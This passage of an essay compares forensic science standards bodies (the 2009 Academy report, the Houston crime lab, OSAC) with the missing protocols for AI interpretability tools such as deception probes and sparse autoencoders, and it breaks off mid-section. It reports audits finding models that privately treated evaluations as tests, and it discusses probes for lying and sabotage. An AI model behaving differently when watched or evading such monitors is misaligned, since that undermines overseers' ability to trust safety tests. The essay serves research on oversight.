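# Forensic science standards bodies as a model for interpretability protocols

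## What was wrong in forensic science, and what interpretability lacks

Forensic science examines physical and digital traces, such as fingerprints, blood, fibers or computer files, to help settle questions in criminal and civil cases. Interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the inside of a neural network, a program whose behavior comes from numbers set during training rather than rules a person wrote. In both fields, a specialist looks at something a layperson cannot read and reports what it means, for example that a print came from a particular finger or that a model has recognized that someone is testing it. The juror or regulator who receives the report usually cannot repeat the work, which raises the question of what must be in place before they can reasonably rely on it.

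The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) found that most forensic disciplines had no coherent way of enforcing operating standards, and that many had little research behind them. The United States has since set up a national organization for forensic standards, and researchers have begun to measure how often examiners err. Interpretability has no agreed operating standard today, so the forensic record is a natural place to look for what works and what doesn't.

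### The terms of quality control

Six terms recur in discussions of how a laboratory earns trust, and people often confuse them. Seized-drug testing shows how they differ.

A standard is a document in which a recognized body sets requirements or recommendations for a practice. *Strengthening Oversight of Forensic Science Practice*, the chapter on quality control in the council's report, describes a working group on seized drugs that sorted analytical techniques into three classes by how well they tell substances apart. The group recommended that an analyst use at least one technique from the top class and confirm the result with another test. A protocol is narrower than a standard. It is the written, step-by-step procedure that analysts follow for one kind of examination, down to the amount of sample and the instrument settings. Each laboratory wrote its own protocols, and whether they matched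 the working group's standard depended on its examiners.

Validation is testing that shows how well a method performs for a stated purpose, and within what limits. For a drug test, it would show how often the test names the wrong substance and below what quantity it stops working. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, calls for laboratories to validate their procedures before using them in casework. Agreement between analysts does not validate a method. The law professor Erin Murphy illustrates this with palm reading in *Forensic Evidence*. Palm readers may agree on the length and significance of every line in a hand, but no evidence connects those lines to how long or how well the person will live. A written standard could make palm readers more consistent without making their readings more accurate.

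A proficiency test checks an analyst or laboratory using a sample with a known answer. The analyst may know that it is a test or, if the test is blind, may take it for ordinary work. Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that a laboratory is competent to perform named tests. An accredited laboratory works to established standards and has a routine for noticing departures from them, but the council warned that accredited laboratories still make mistakes. Certification is for individuals, who typically complete a set course of training and experience and pass an examination prepared by peers.

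### Forensic practice before 2009

In the early 1990s the FBI began sponsoring scientific working groups, committees that wrote guidelines for particular forensic disciplines. By 2009 there were groups for fingerprints, firearms, shoeprints, bloodstains, documents and DNA, among others. The groups took care over their procedures. The drug group, for example, opened its drafts to public comment for at least 60 days and adopted a text only if two-thirds of the core members present voted for it. But each group's chair decided who could join, the guidelines had no legal force, and enforcement was left to whichever agency was in charge of the laboratory. The National Research Council wrote that even where protocols existed, they were often "vague and not enforced in any meaningful way."

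Some of what the standards groups published was also weak. A 2005 guideline on comparing hairs told examiners to leave probabilities and population statistics out of their interpretation, and to consider what an association meant given the known circumstances of the case. The second instruction encourages examiners to let other evidence influence how they interpret the hair. The firearms group's website offered a kit of arguments for persuading courts to admit firearms evidence.

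When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, set out to replace the groups, it started from criticisms that Judge Harry Edwards, co-chair of the Academy committee, had made in 2010. NIST (2014) summarized him as saying that the groups needed regular funding, membership criteria, specific and enforceable standards, a mandate for the forensic community to follow those standards, and follow-up to measure whether the work had any effect.

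Only New York, Oklahoma and Texas required forensic laboratories to be accredited, but many sought accreditation voluntarily. In a 2005 census of 351 publicly funded crime laboratories, 78 percent were accredited by the main accrediting body and another 3 percent by some other organization. The larger gap was in fingerprint analysis. By one estimate, 66 percent of fingerprint analyses took place outside crime laboratories, where identification units took no part in accreditation.

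Houston's police crime laboratory was unaccredited, and its DNA section had no outside audit until 2002. In November of that year, the television station KHOU broadcast a report on the laboratory's DNA work. William Thompson, a forensic expert whom KHOU had asked to investigate, told Government Technology that analysts ran no proper scientific controls, gave misleading testimony and often computed statistics in a way that hurt the accused. Auditors inspected the DNA section in mid-December, and it closed within a week. A retest later exonerated Josiah Sutton, who had been convicted of rape.

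The city eventually hired a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to investigate. In *Lessons Learned from the Investigation of the HPD Crime Lab*, he reported that the investigators had reviewed more than 3,500 cases. They found major issues, problems that cast significant doubt on the work or its conclusions, in 43 of 135 DNA cases. They also found major issues in 180 of 850 cases of serology, the older typing of blood and other body fluids, in which the defendant had gone to prison. The DNA figure, 32 percent, is not an error rate for the whole DNA section, since about half of those cases were convictions that the investigators chose because outside retesting had failed to confirm the original result or had not yet taken place. Major issues were much rarer in toxicology, where the investigators found only one in the 213 cases they reviewed.

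The DNA and serology work went wrong partly through poor technique and partly through selective reporting. *Fifth Report of the Independent Investigator* (Bromwich, 2006) described analysts who tended to report results that fitted the suspect or the rest of the case and to leave out those that did not. In 1988 an analyst found blood at the scene of a double murder that matched neither the victims nor the police's suspect at the time, and reported the result as "inconclusive." In 1995 the police had a new suspect, Derrick Leon Jackson, whose blood type did fit. Without running a new test, the analyst added conclusive findings to the old worksheets and reported that the blood was consistent with Jackson's type. Bromwich could not establish whether the wider pattern came from fraud or from analysts' lack of confidence in their own results.

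The laboratory's managers had given up on accreditation, and its staff had little contact with other forensic scientists. In Bromwich's account, this isolation left them unable to judge how bad their practices were. The investigation's final report called for new tests in at least 413 cases that had ended in conviction, according to the Innocence Project's *New tests urged in audit of Houston lab* (2007).

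### The Academy's findings and recommendations

Congress authorized the Academy's study in 2005, and the committee met eight times in 2007 and 2008. The study's best-known finding was that nuclear DNA analysis was the only method scientists had rigorously shown to connect a piece of evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

The committee found that evidence was missing, but did not evaluate each discipline in detail. It judged that laboratory chemistry generally had a better scientific basis than comparison by eye, and that fingerprint analysis had more research and firmer protocols than bite-mark analysis. A method too imprecise to identify an individual might still be used for classification. For instance, examining a hair under a microscope might reliably indicate some characteristics of the person it came from.

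The committee was also concerned that what examiners know about a case can bias their judgment. It cited experiments in which Itiel Dror and colleagues changed fingerprint experts' decisions about the same print by presenting it in a different context. The forensic community had done so little to address such bias that the committee could not say how large the problem was. The courts had not made up for this, since trial judges rarely excluded prosecution experts.

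The first of the committee's 13 recommendations was for Congress to create an independent National Institute of Forensic Science. The committee considered giving the job to an existing agency and decided against it. The Department of Justice exists to enforce the law, so its interests could conflict with those of a science that must serve defendants as well. NIST had an eminent history in setting standards but limited ties to forensic practitioners. The committee wanted the new institute, with money from Congress and with NIST as a partner on technical work, to:

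- fund peer-reviewed research on whether each method is valid, and on how accurate it is in realistic cases across a representative sample of examiners and laboratories;
- encourage studies of observer bias, including the effect of knowing the suspect's background or the investigator's theory, and then write operating procedures to reduce it;
- pay state and local governments to take public laboratories out of the administrative control of police and prosecutors;
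- develop protocols and tools for validation and proficiency testing, along with standard terminology and model reports, because examiners used words such as "match" and "consistent with" in no uniform sense;
- set the terms for mandatory accreditation of every laboratory and mandatory certification of every forensic professional.

The committee worried more about the shortage of knowledge than about any other shortage it found. It noted that more money and staff might reduce backlogs but would not help a discipline that could not extract valid information from the evidence.

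### What came of the recommendations

Congress never created the institute. Less ambitious measures followed, some of them directed by NIST, according to *First impressions matter* (Cole and Sola, 2025), a study of why fingerprint practice has been slow to adopt statistical methods.

One was an advisory body, the National Commission on Forensic Science, which the Department of Justice established in 2013 in partnership with NIST. The department's *National Commission on Forensic Science* page lists laboratory staff, researchers, police, prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges as members. The deputy attorney general and the director of NIST co-chaired it. The Department of Justice, which the Academy had thought unfit to govern forensic science, thus helped lead the commission and received its advice.

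The commission first met in February 2014 under a two-year charter, which the attorney general renewed once, in 2015. In April 2017 a new attorney general, Jeff Sessions, announced that the Justice Department would not renew it again (Gurman, 2017, *Sessions says Justice Department will end forensic science commission*). Because the charter needed renewal every two years, the commission could end without anyone having to abolish it. Murphy feared that its tasks would return to the exclusive control of prosecutors. According to *The Justice Department’s Explanation for the End of the National Commission* (2017), everyone at the last meeting knew that nobody had intended the commission to be permanent.

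The Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC) was the more durable result. NIST and the Department of Justice set it up in 2014 to take over from the working groups and to develop and promote standards. By NIST's count, it has more than 800 members and affiliates. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* says the 2009 report also prompted a wave of new studies, and that laboratories and lawyers have started to ask how much research is enough.

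### How an interpretability tool produces a claim

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called activations, as the network processes an input. An interpretability claim is a statement about what the model represents or computes internally, based on those activations or on the weights, which are the numbers set by training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many techniques for making such claims, including probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis.

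A probe is a small classifier that an analyst trains on a model's activations to detect a property. Early studies tested, for example, whether a language model's activations encode the length of a sentence. The analyst runs many sentences through the model, saves the activations at one layer, labels each set with the length of its sentence and trains the probe on part of the collection. If the probe can predict the length of sentences that were not in its training data, the analyst claims that the layer represents sentence length. The same procedure with honest and deceptive statements produces a deception detector. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

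A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that an analyst trains, without labels, to rewrite each of a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands and to reconstruct the original from those few. A person or another model then looks at the inputs on which a feature is most active and names it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and named it after the bridge. Although the feature comes from training, its name is a reader's judgment, like an examiner's verdict on a smudged fingerprint.

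Circuit analysts try to explain a model's behavior by identifying a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they believe produces it. They switch components off, or replace their activations with those from a different input, and watch whether the behavior changes. One well-known example concerns sentences such as "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to," which a small language model correctly completes with "Ann." Researchers traced this to about two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. By their account, some heads register that Tom appears twice, others then suppress the repeated name, and others finally copy the remaining name to the end.

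### Who relies on the claims

Developers already use readings of this kind when they examine a model before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer tool from Anthropic that turns activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model took the situation for a test but did not say so. Training does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked those cases with independent methods.

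Anthropic put a number on a similar claim about Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readings connect this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that confusing wording and incomplete results leave the true prevalence unclear, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior. Readers therefore cannot tell how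 much to discount the safety test results.

An outsider would also ask how often the investigator is right about transcripts where someone already knows the answer, and whether a second team would give the same transcripts the same scores. A forensic laboratory would use validation and proficiency testing to answer these questions. The answers matter because pre-release reviews feed into larger judgments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, based partly on the company's alignment assessment, that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (aims at odds with their developer's) that nobody has noticed.

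Interpretability has fewer written standards than forensic science had in 2009. Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving, and cite recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims. Forensic examiners at least had the working groups' guidelines, and most public crime laboratories were accredited. An analyst who trains a probe or names a feature has no equivalent guidelines to follow, and no accrediting body inspects the result. The two fields are alike in that Anthropic's own staff examine Anthropic's models, much as Houston's analysts worked for the police department whose cases they handled. This does not show that any particular reading is biased, but the Academy wanted to end the arrangement in forensic science because analysts who must answer a question for an investigation sometimes face pressure to sacrifice sound method for expediency.

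## How forensic standards are written, approved and adopted

In the United States, OSAC subcommittees for individual disciplines, such as firearms or trace evidence, draft forensic standards. A standards developing organization (SDO) then revises each draft, puts it to a vote and publishes it. OSAC also keeps the OSAC Registry, a list of the standards it has approved and encourages laboratories to adopt.

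One SDO is ASTM International, which publishes standards for many industries. Another is the Academy Standards Board, which began with a $1.5 million grant from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences in 2015. The grant was for the academy to become an accredited SDO and offer its standards free of charge (Ambrosius, *Celebrating Ten Years of the AAFS Standards Board*). The board now has more than 350 volunteers and 15 consensus bodies, the committees that vote on standards. OSAC also depends on volunteers, and OSAC (2026) estimates that they work more than 100,000 hours a year, about as much as 50 full-time employees.

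### One standard's path to the Registry

The *Standard Guide for Forensic Examination of Fibers* covers how to identify a textile fiber and compare it with fibers from a known source, such as a suspect's coat. OSAC's Trace Materials Subcommittee drafted it. At the time, such a draft had to go before a Scientific and Technical Review Panel, which NIST appointed for that one document. Under the procedure in OSAC's *Scientific & Technical Review Panels*, the panelists commented on the draft, the subcommittee revised it, and the panel published a final report with its members' names and any issues it thought remained.

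The fiber panel first met in April 2022 and finished in October. Its final report, OSAC (2022), lists eight members, five from crime laboratories or police agencies, including the FBI, and three from two universities and a national laboratory. They judged the draft thorough and clear. The draft requires an examiner to use at least three kinds of microscope to identify a fiber, and to add at least a comparison microscope and a technique for comparing color when comparing two fibers.

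Some of the panel's comments were about details. For example, the panel had persuaded the subcommittee to add round colorless polyester to a list of fibers so common that finding them means little. It then decided that these fibers vary more than colorless cotton does, and asked the subcommittee to remove them.

The panel also suggested withholding certain information from examiners who run the instrumental tests, so that it could not influence them. Its members disagreed about whether this was practical or even desirable. The subcommittee replied that some laboratories lacked the resources, and the panel accepted the answer but recorded that limited resources had ruled out a possibly useful procedure. The Academy had asked in 2009 for operating procedures to reduce this kind of bias. A standard can recommend a step without requiring it, so the lack of resources at some laboratories was arguably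 a weak reason to drop the idea for all of them.

OSAC also invites public comment on its drafts, and the subcommittee must address the comments before a draft can advance. The fiber guide then joined the Registry as an "OSAC Proposed Standard," a status that lets laboratories start using a document while an SDO works on it. ASTM published its version in late 2025 (OSAC, 2025). On July 7, 2026, more than four years after the review panel first met, that version replaced the proposed one on the Registry (OSAC, 2026).

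### Who votes at an SDO

Each consensus body at the Academy Standards Board has a fixed membership, and no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats. The six categories are academics and researchers, legal and criminal justice professionals, producers such as equipment makers, government users, non-government users, and general interest.

A recent appeal concerned how the board draws these categories. A forensic document examiner objected to a 2026 training standard, arguing that examiners who had trained full-time dominated the committee over those who had trained part-time in the private sector. The Academy Standards Board (2026) answered that balance depends on the kind of interest a member has in the standard, not on training or credentials. The largest category held seven of the committee's 25 seats. The board also pointed out that an appeal can challenge only the procedure,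 not a standard's technical content.

The one-third rule is weaker than it looks because government and non-government users count as separate categories, so together they could hold nearly two-thirds of the seats. In its defense, the board said that most of the seats it filled between 2018 and 2025 went to academics, producers and legal professionals. But such people can be hard to find. In 2018 the board left one seat on the document committee empty because nobody had applied in the consumer category, and in September 2026 OSAC (2026) published an appeal from ASTM's forensic committee for more regulators, court representatives and manufacturers.

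### The 2025 reorganization

Until October 2025, OSAC's governing board, the Forensic Science Standards Board, reviewed and approved each standard before it went on the Registry. NIST's *OSAC Redefines Structure, Authorities, and Processes for Greater Impact* announced that the board would instead concentrate on strategy, policy and the criteria for approval. A new nine-member Standards Review Panel approves proposed standards. OSAC's scientific area committees, each of which oversees a group of subcommittees, approve the versions that standards development organizations (SDOs) publish.

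OSAC also cut its subcommittees from 22 to 19 by closing those for fire and explosion investigation, speaker recognition, and forensic odontology (the study of dental evidence). It added an area committee for emerging technologies, where a task group can develop a new subject before OSAC decides whether to give it a permanent place.

OSAC's *Registry Approval Process* sets out the current steps. A subcommittee asks the governing board to approve the idea for a standard, then writes a draft. The review panel comments on the draft during a 30-day public comment period. After the subcommittee revises the draft, the area committee and the panel score it, and the panel decides whether to list it on the Registry.

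The scores run from 0 to 5 on a long set of questions. Under OSAC's *Standards Review Rubric Scoring Model* (2026), reviewers agree on one score per question, and the results determine what happens next:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A zero on any question | The draft goes back to the subcommittee |
| An average of 3 or below | The draft goes back to the subcommittee |
| A 1 on any question | Reviewers must hold a ballot |
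| An average between 3 and 4 | Reviewers must hold a ballot |
| An average of 4 or more, with no 0 or 1 | The draft advances automatically |

A zero means the draft leaves out an applicable topic or treats it without substance, and high marks elsewhere cannot make up for it. Similar rules apply to standards that SDOs have already published, although a subcommittee can ask for an exception if the zero concerns a requirement new in 2026.

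The reorganization could make scrutiny stricter in some ways. The new panel can refuse a draft, whereas the old review panels could only recommend changes. OSAC's *Standards Review Panel* (2026) lists a chair, two researchers, two practitioners and one expert each in statistics, law, quality assurance and human factors, the study of how people's abilities and biases affect their work. A statistician therefore takes part in every decision on a proposed standard. OSAC disbanded its separate task groups for statistics and quality, but each area committee gained four voting members, one from each of the same four specialties. The committee for pattern and impression evidence, which has four subcommittees, would then have ten members: a chair, a vice chair, four subcommittee chairs and the four specialists. The specialists would be a minority but could decide a close vote.

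The new process also has drawbacks. NIST used to pick a new panel to suit each document, but now nine people have to cover every discipline. In August 2026 they were reviewing drafts on subjects including sexual assault kits, automated fingerprint and face identification, and the preparation of isotope samples from human remains. The old panels had to publish a report on each draft, so outsiders can learn that the fiber panel discussed withholding information from examiners. OSAC's description of the new panel does not mention such a report. When an SDO's version comes back for approval, the chair of the subcommittee that drafted the original sits on the committee that decides, and the governing board does not routinely vote afterwards.

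*Standards in the OSAC Registry*, by Stolorow, Desiderio and colleagues, credited the old panels with more rigorous reviews and less bias. Some of the writers were OSAC staff and the paper offered no measurements, so it is weak evidence that the panels worked. It shows that people inside OSAC valued the panels shortly before the reorganization replaced them.

Reviewers sometimes reject standards. The agenda for OSAC's August *Forensic Science Standards Board Meeting* (2026) lists 22 documents for posting to the Registry in August and September and five that did not pass. One of the five was ASTM's 2025 guide to sampling seized drugs, although an earlier edition had been among the most widely used standards on the Registry.

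### How many standards exist, and who uses them

The Registry has grown steadily, and so has the number of forensic providers that tell OSAC they use it. A provider may be a full crime laboratory or, for example, a police unit that examines only fingerprints.

| Date | Standards on the Registry | Providers reporting |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 178 | 150 |
| August 2025 | more than 230 | more than 245 |
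| September 2026 | 262 | more than 290 |

The first column is only a rough measure of output. In September 2026 OSAC added 14 standards, but five replaced proposed versions of the same documents, so the total rose by nine. Replacing the fiber guide in July completed years of work but did not change the total.

Uptake is harder to measure. OSAC analyzed the forms that the 150 providers had submitted by January 2024, from 31 states and four foreign countries. They reported 2,259 full or partial implementations of standards, an average of about 15 per provider. This total counts full and partial implementations equally and combines very different documents. Ninety-three providers reported using the general laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and 64 reported a guide to handling firearms and ammunition safely. Fifty-six reported a standard for validating the interpretation of DNA mixtures, which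 are samples that contain DNA from several people.

Earlier surveys suggest that publishing more standards does not quickly increase the number of providers using them. In 2021, when OSAC asked about 46 standards, 138 providers reported using at least one. A year later, OSAC asked about 95 standards and received more responses, but only 128 providers reported using any. Different providers may have answered each time, so the drop does not necessarily mean that any provider stopped using standards.

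By September 2026, more than 290 providers were reporting. OSAC's *Forensic Science Service Providers* counts more than 420 publicly funded crime laboratories and thousands of smaller providers, including the kind of fingerprint units that were not accredited before 2009. If every provider that reported were a public laboratory, about 70 percent of those laboratories would be taking part. The true share is probably lower, since smaller and foreign providers can report too, and the share of all providers is much lower still.

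Using the standards and reporting their use are both voluntary, and providers may adopt only the portions that suit them. The count therefore misses laboratories that follow a standard without reporting it to OSAC. It may also overstate how closely the reporting laboratories comply, because they describe their own practice. None of these figures measures whether examiners now make fewer mistakes.

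### The dispute over "vacuous" standards

A laboratory can also comply fully with a standard that requires very little. Morrison, Neumann and Geoghegan (2020), in *Vacuous standards*, argued that this was true of some documents that began at OSAC. They describe a vacuous standard as one with few and often vague requirements, which laboratories can meet with little effort but which are not enough to produce scientifically valid results.

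Their two examples came from bloodstain pattern analysis, in which examiners use the shape and position of bloodstains to infer how the blood was shed. OSAC had drafted both standards, the Academy Standards Board had published them, and OSAC was asking for comments on whether to add them to the Registry. The first, on quality assurance, required laboratories to have a series of written procedures but let each laboratory decide almost everything in them. The second, on validation, let each laboratory choose most of its procedures and which aspects of performance to measure.

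The three authors proposed eight requirements for a validation standard. In substance, a laboratory would have to:

- validate a method before using it for evidence, and test the whole method, since testing its parts separately is not enough;
- use test material that reflects the conditions of the case;
- run enough trials to support the performance it claims;
- test the individual examiner if the result depends on who does the work, and otherwise check that the examiner can follow the protocol;
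- make sure the examiner cannot know or guess the right answers, or how many of each there are;
- set the pass mark in advance and keep it from the examiner.

The paper uses a simple example to show why the number of trials matters. If a method wrongly reports a positive in 100 out of 1,000 negative samples, a laboratory can reasonably put its false-positive rate at about 10 percent. One error in ten samples gives the same percentage but is far too little evidence for the claim. According to the paper, the bloodstain validation standard contained none of the eight requirements. The standard called for validation before use but immediately allowed exceptions, so the paper did not count this as a requirement.

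The paper's main concern is the courts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable, and listed the existence of standards controlling a technique's operation as one sign of reliability. A judge who sees that a standard exists may not ask what it requires, so the paper concludes that having no standard would be better than having a vacuous one.

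Mohammed and colleagues published a response in 2021. In *Reply to Response to Vacuous standards*, Morrison, Neumann and colleagues (2021) wrote that the response described how the Academy Standards Board develops the drafts it receives from OSAC and expressed confidence that consensus makes standards more robust, but did not address the criticisms of the two standards' content. The reply had 11 signatories, including William Thompson, who had examined the Houston laboratory's DNA work. They argued that the response had the logic backward, because experts should agree on a method when tests show that it performs well, and their agreement cannot replace those tests. They also rejected the view that the original article was an attack on OSAC, whose aims they supported.

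The critics are right on this point. If the two bloodstain standards were as empty as they said, a proper vote by a balanced committee did not prevent it. But the critics chose only two examples and said these were not representative, so their examples do not show how common such standards were. They also did not claim to know whether the committees had failed to follow their procedures or the procedures were at fault.

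OSAC's rules have since come closer to the critics' list. OSAC's *Mandatory Requirements for Standards Development* (2026) requires any standard on validation to call for a plan that specifies the experiments, a minimum sample size, test material with known properties and the minimum performance a method must reach. The plan's required contents do not include hiding the right answers from the examiner.

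One question in OSAC's *Standards and Technical Guidance Documents Review Rubric Questions* (2026) is about how well a standard for an examination method covers studies of the method's performance or, if nobody has done any, how well it covers their absence. A draft that clearly discloses the lack of studies can therefore score well on that question. This disclosure is useful to a court, which can discount the evidence, but it does not make the method any better tested.

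### What this suggests for interpretability

A body writing interpretability standards would need to take particular care over who votes, because many of the people who know the tools best work for the companies whose models the tools examine. A one-third cap on each category's votes would limit those companies only if all their employees counted as one category. If research scientists and safety evaluators counted separately, developers could hold most of the votes while every category stayed under the cap. The remaining seats would need to go to academics, independent evaluators, regulators and others who rely on the results. The body should probably pay some of them, because forensic committees have struggled to fill such seats with volunteers.

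At least one group outside the drafting committee should be able to block a document because its content is weak. An appeal limited to procedure cannot do this, and an advisory panel can give way, as the fiber panel did. OSAC's new review panel is a better model, provided that the body also publishes the panel's reasons, as the old system required. The body could also let the panel's statistician, acting alone, return any draft that does not require analysts to measure error rates. This would occasionally delay a document when the statistician is wrong.

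Reviewers can tell a demanding standard from an empty one by asking whether a careless team could comply without changing anything it does. Suppose a draft requires analysts to "document the procedure used to validate a deception probe." A team that tested its probe on a dozen easy examples could comply by writing that down. A stricter draft would require the team to report how often the probe flags honest answers, using a set number of examples that someone else has chosen and labeled. A team with a bad probe could still comply, but it would have to report the probe's poor results.

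Length and technical detail are poor guides to a standard's quality. Morrison and colleagues cite a seemingly detailed standard for identifying speakers from visual displays of their voices, which was vague at the crucial steps and did not lead to valid results. It would be more reliable to test a draft interpretability standard on past claims that later turned out to be false. If the analysts who made those claims would have met every requirement without having to report anything that cast doubt on them, the draft needs more work.

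## What a written protocol for an interpretability tool would have to fix

An interpretability protocol would have to be as detailed as a forensic one, because competent analysts can examine the same kind of network and disagree about how it works. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) begins its case for auditing with two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of one mechanism.

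The networks were small and had learned to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a short list. Such a network receives two reorderings of, for example, five items and must name the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network relies on representation theory, a branch of mathematics that turns each reordering into a matrix. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same setup and "came to completely different conclusions." In their account, neurons track partial facts about the result, such as whether a certain item ends up in a certain place, and the network combines these facts to identify the answer.

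Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both teams had missed and proposed an explanation that partly unites the two earlier ones. They tested it by turning it into a program that reads the network's weights and guarantees a minimum accuracy. A good explanation should let the program do this faster than trying every input. For networks trained on five items, their program ran three times faster and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone.

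Lan and colleagues conclude that both earlier studies were partly right but inconsistent methods made them impossible to compare. But Stander and colleagues had copied the network and the task exactly, so a protocol that fixed only the setup would not have prevented the conflict. The protocol would also have needed to specify the test an explanation must pass before an analyst may report it.

### Choices for a probe

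An analyst who builds a deception probe must choose its training data, the layer and the tokens (words or pieces of words) at which it reads the model, a baseline for comparison, and the score above which it flags deception.

Of these choices, the training data seems to matter most. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on one language model, using paired examples in which the model stated the same fact under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to be deceptive. The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer, 2.5 percent for the set of facts and 0.6 percent for the choice of tokens. In a larger model, the wording accounted for 71.0 percent. But the team tried only three layers of the first model, so the small figure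 for layers does not show that any layer would work.

On one test of lying under pressure, a probe trained with the usual instructions scored 0.374. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a deceptive answer above an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. Instructions written for lying under pressure raised the score to 0.697, but Natarajan and colleagues chose them after running every candidate on the test. When they used separate data to choose one probe for all ten of their tests, it beat the usual probe by only 0.03 on average. A protocol should therefore require analysts to choose the training instructions before they see any test results.

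Poor training data can also lead a probe to detect the wrong thing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight published probes that differ mainly in their training data, using tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually goes along with it. In one test, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so a probe that detects disobedience instead of falsehood labels the right answer false and the wrong one true. The other two tests separate truth from what the model is likely to say and from what a character it is playing believes. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. The team's own new probe passed all three, but it would be more convincing if it also passed tests designed by someone else.

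The layer and the tokens are easier to write down. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage, specifies six layers at fixed fractions of a model's depth, from 0.3 to 0.9, so that the same instruction works for models of different sizes. It also gives the scaling of the activations, the training objective and the rule for choosing the final version of the probe. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens of each statement because the text by then reveals whether the statement is true, and a probe could learn to detect that rather than the intention to deceive.

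Some lists of good practice already exist. Barez and colleagues ask researchers who use probes to:

- compare the probe with one trained on random labels;
- use the simplest probe that works;
- test whether the model uses the information, for example by removing it from the activations and watching for a change in behavior;
- report results across layers as well as the best one;
- keep the claim that information is present separate from the claim that the model uses it;
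- repeat the analysis with different random seeds and different splits of the data.

Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can achieve by memorizing. If a probe is right 90 percent of the time with real labels and 85 percent with random ones, little of its success comes from the property it is supposed to detect. The removal test is less conclusive when nothing changes, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues accept probes as detectors but list judging a model's safety from probe results as an improper use.

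The six items cover neither the threshold nor the content of the training data, although the survey elsewhere recommends looking for confounding factors in that data. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting a score like the 0.374 above, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, but anyone who uses a probe as an alarm has to choose one. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends reporting the threshold, the rule that produced it, the data used to set it and any assumption about how bad misses are relative to false alarms.

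*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) adds that researchers should select a probe by the same score they report. The paper also applies its list to its own study and discloses that one type of probe was originally selected by accuracy, while the reported scores were different. A written protocol would have fixed the selection score before the work began.

### Choices for a sparse autoencoder

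SAEs trained on identical data can learn different features if their random seeds differ, so a feature that one analyst reports may be missing from another's SAE. A protocol could have everyone use the same published SAE, which would make results comparable, but they would all depend on the chance outcome of a single training run. Lan and colleagues suggest instead that auditors check whether a feature appears in several runs.

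The protocol must then specify how to select features from the thousands available and how to label them. Researchers often have one language model describe a feature from example passages and another score the description by how well it predicts where else the feature is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these scores depend on the labeling procedure. The study used SAEs for two language models and four scoring methods, and varied the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the description and the description's wording.

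Together these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, for every scoring method and both models. In one case the random draw alone explained 59 percent of the variation and the design less than 7 percent. A researcher who compares two SAE designs using a single draw therefore cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from the designs or from the draw.

van der Ben and colleagues also calculated a reliability coefficient, the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between features. They count anything below 0.5 as poor. With fresh draws, no scoring method reached more than 0.35 on either model. Average scores hid the problem because they barely moved while individual features rose and fell. For three of the four methods, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as little as chance would predict,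 or less. Anyone who picks the top features for closer study would be picking largely at random.

Some of the variation is legitimate, since a feature for programming terms should score differently on computer code and on Wikipedia. But this doesn't explain well why scores and top features also differed between two collections of general web text. Rewording the descriptions, by contrast, did little harm to most scores.

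The study proposes that researchers repeat the scoring with several draws before comparing SAEs, and treat the results with caution if reliability is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. It also recommends reporting the text collection, the number of example passages and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability. The evidence comes from one scoring model and one layer of each language model, so other setups may be more or less stable. Scores could pass this check for consistency even if the labels were wrong.

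### Choices for a circuit

To find the circuit that completes "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to" with "Ann," an analyst has to settle:

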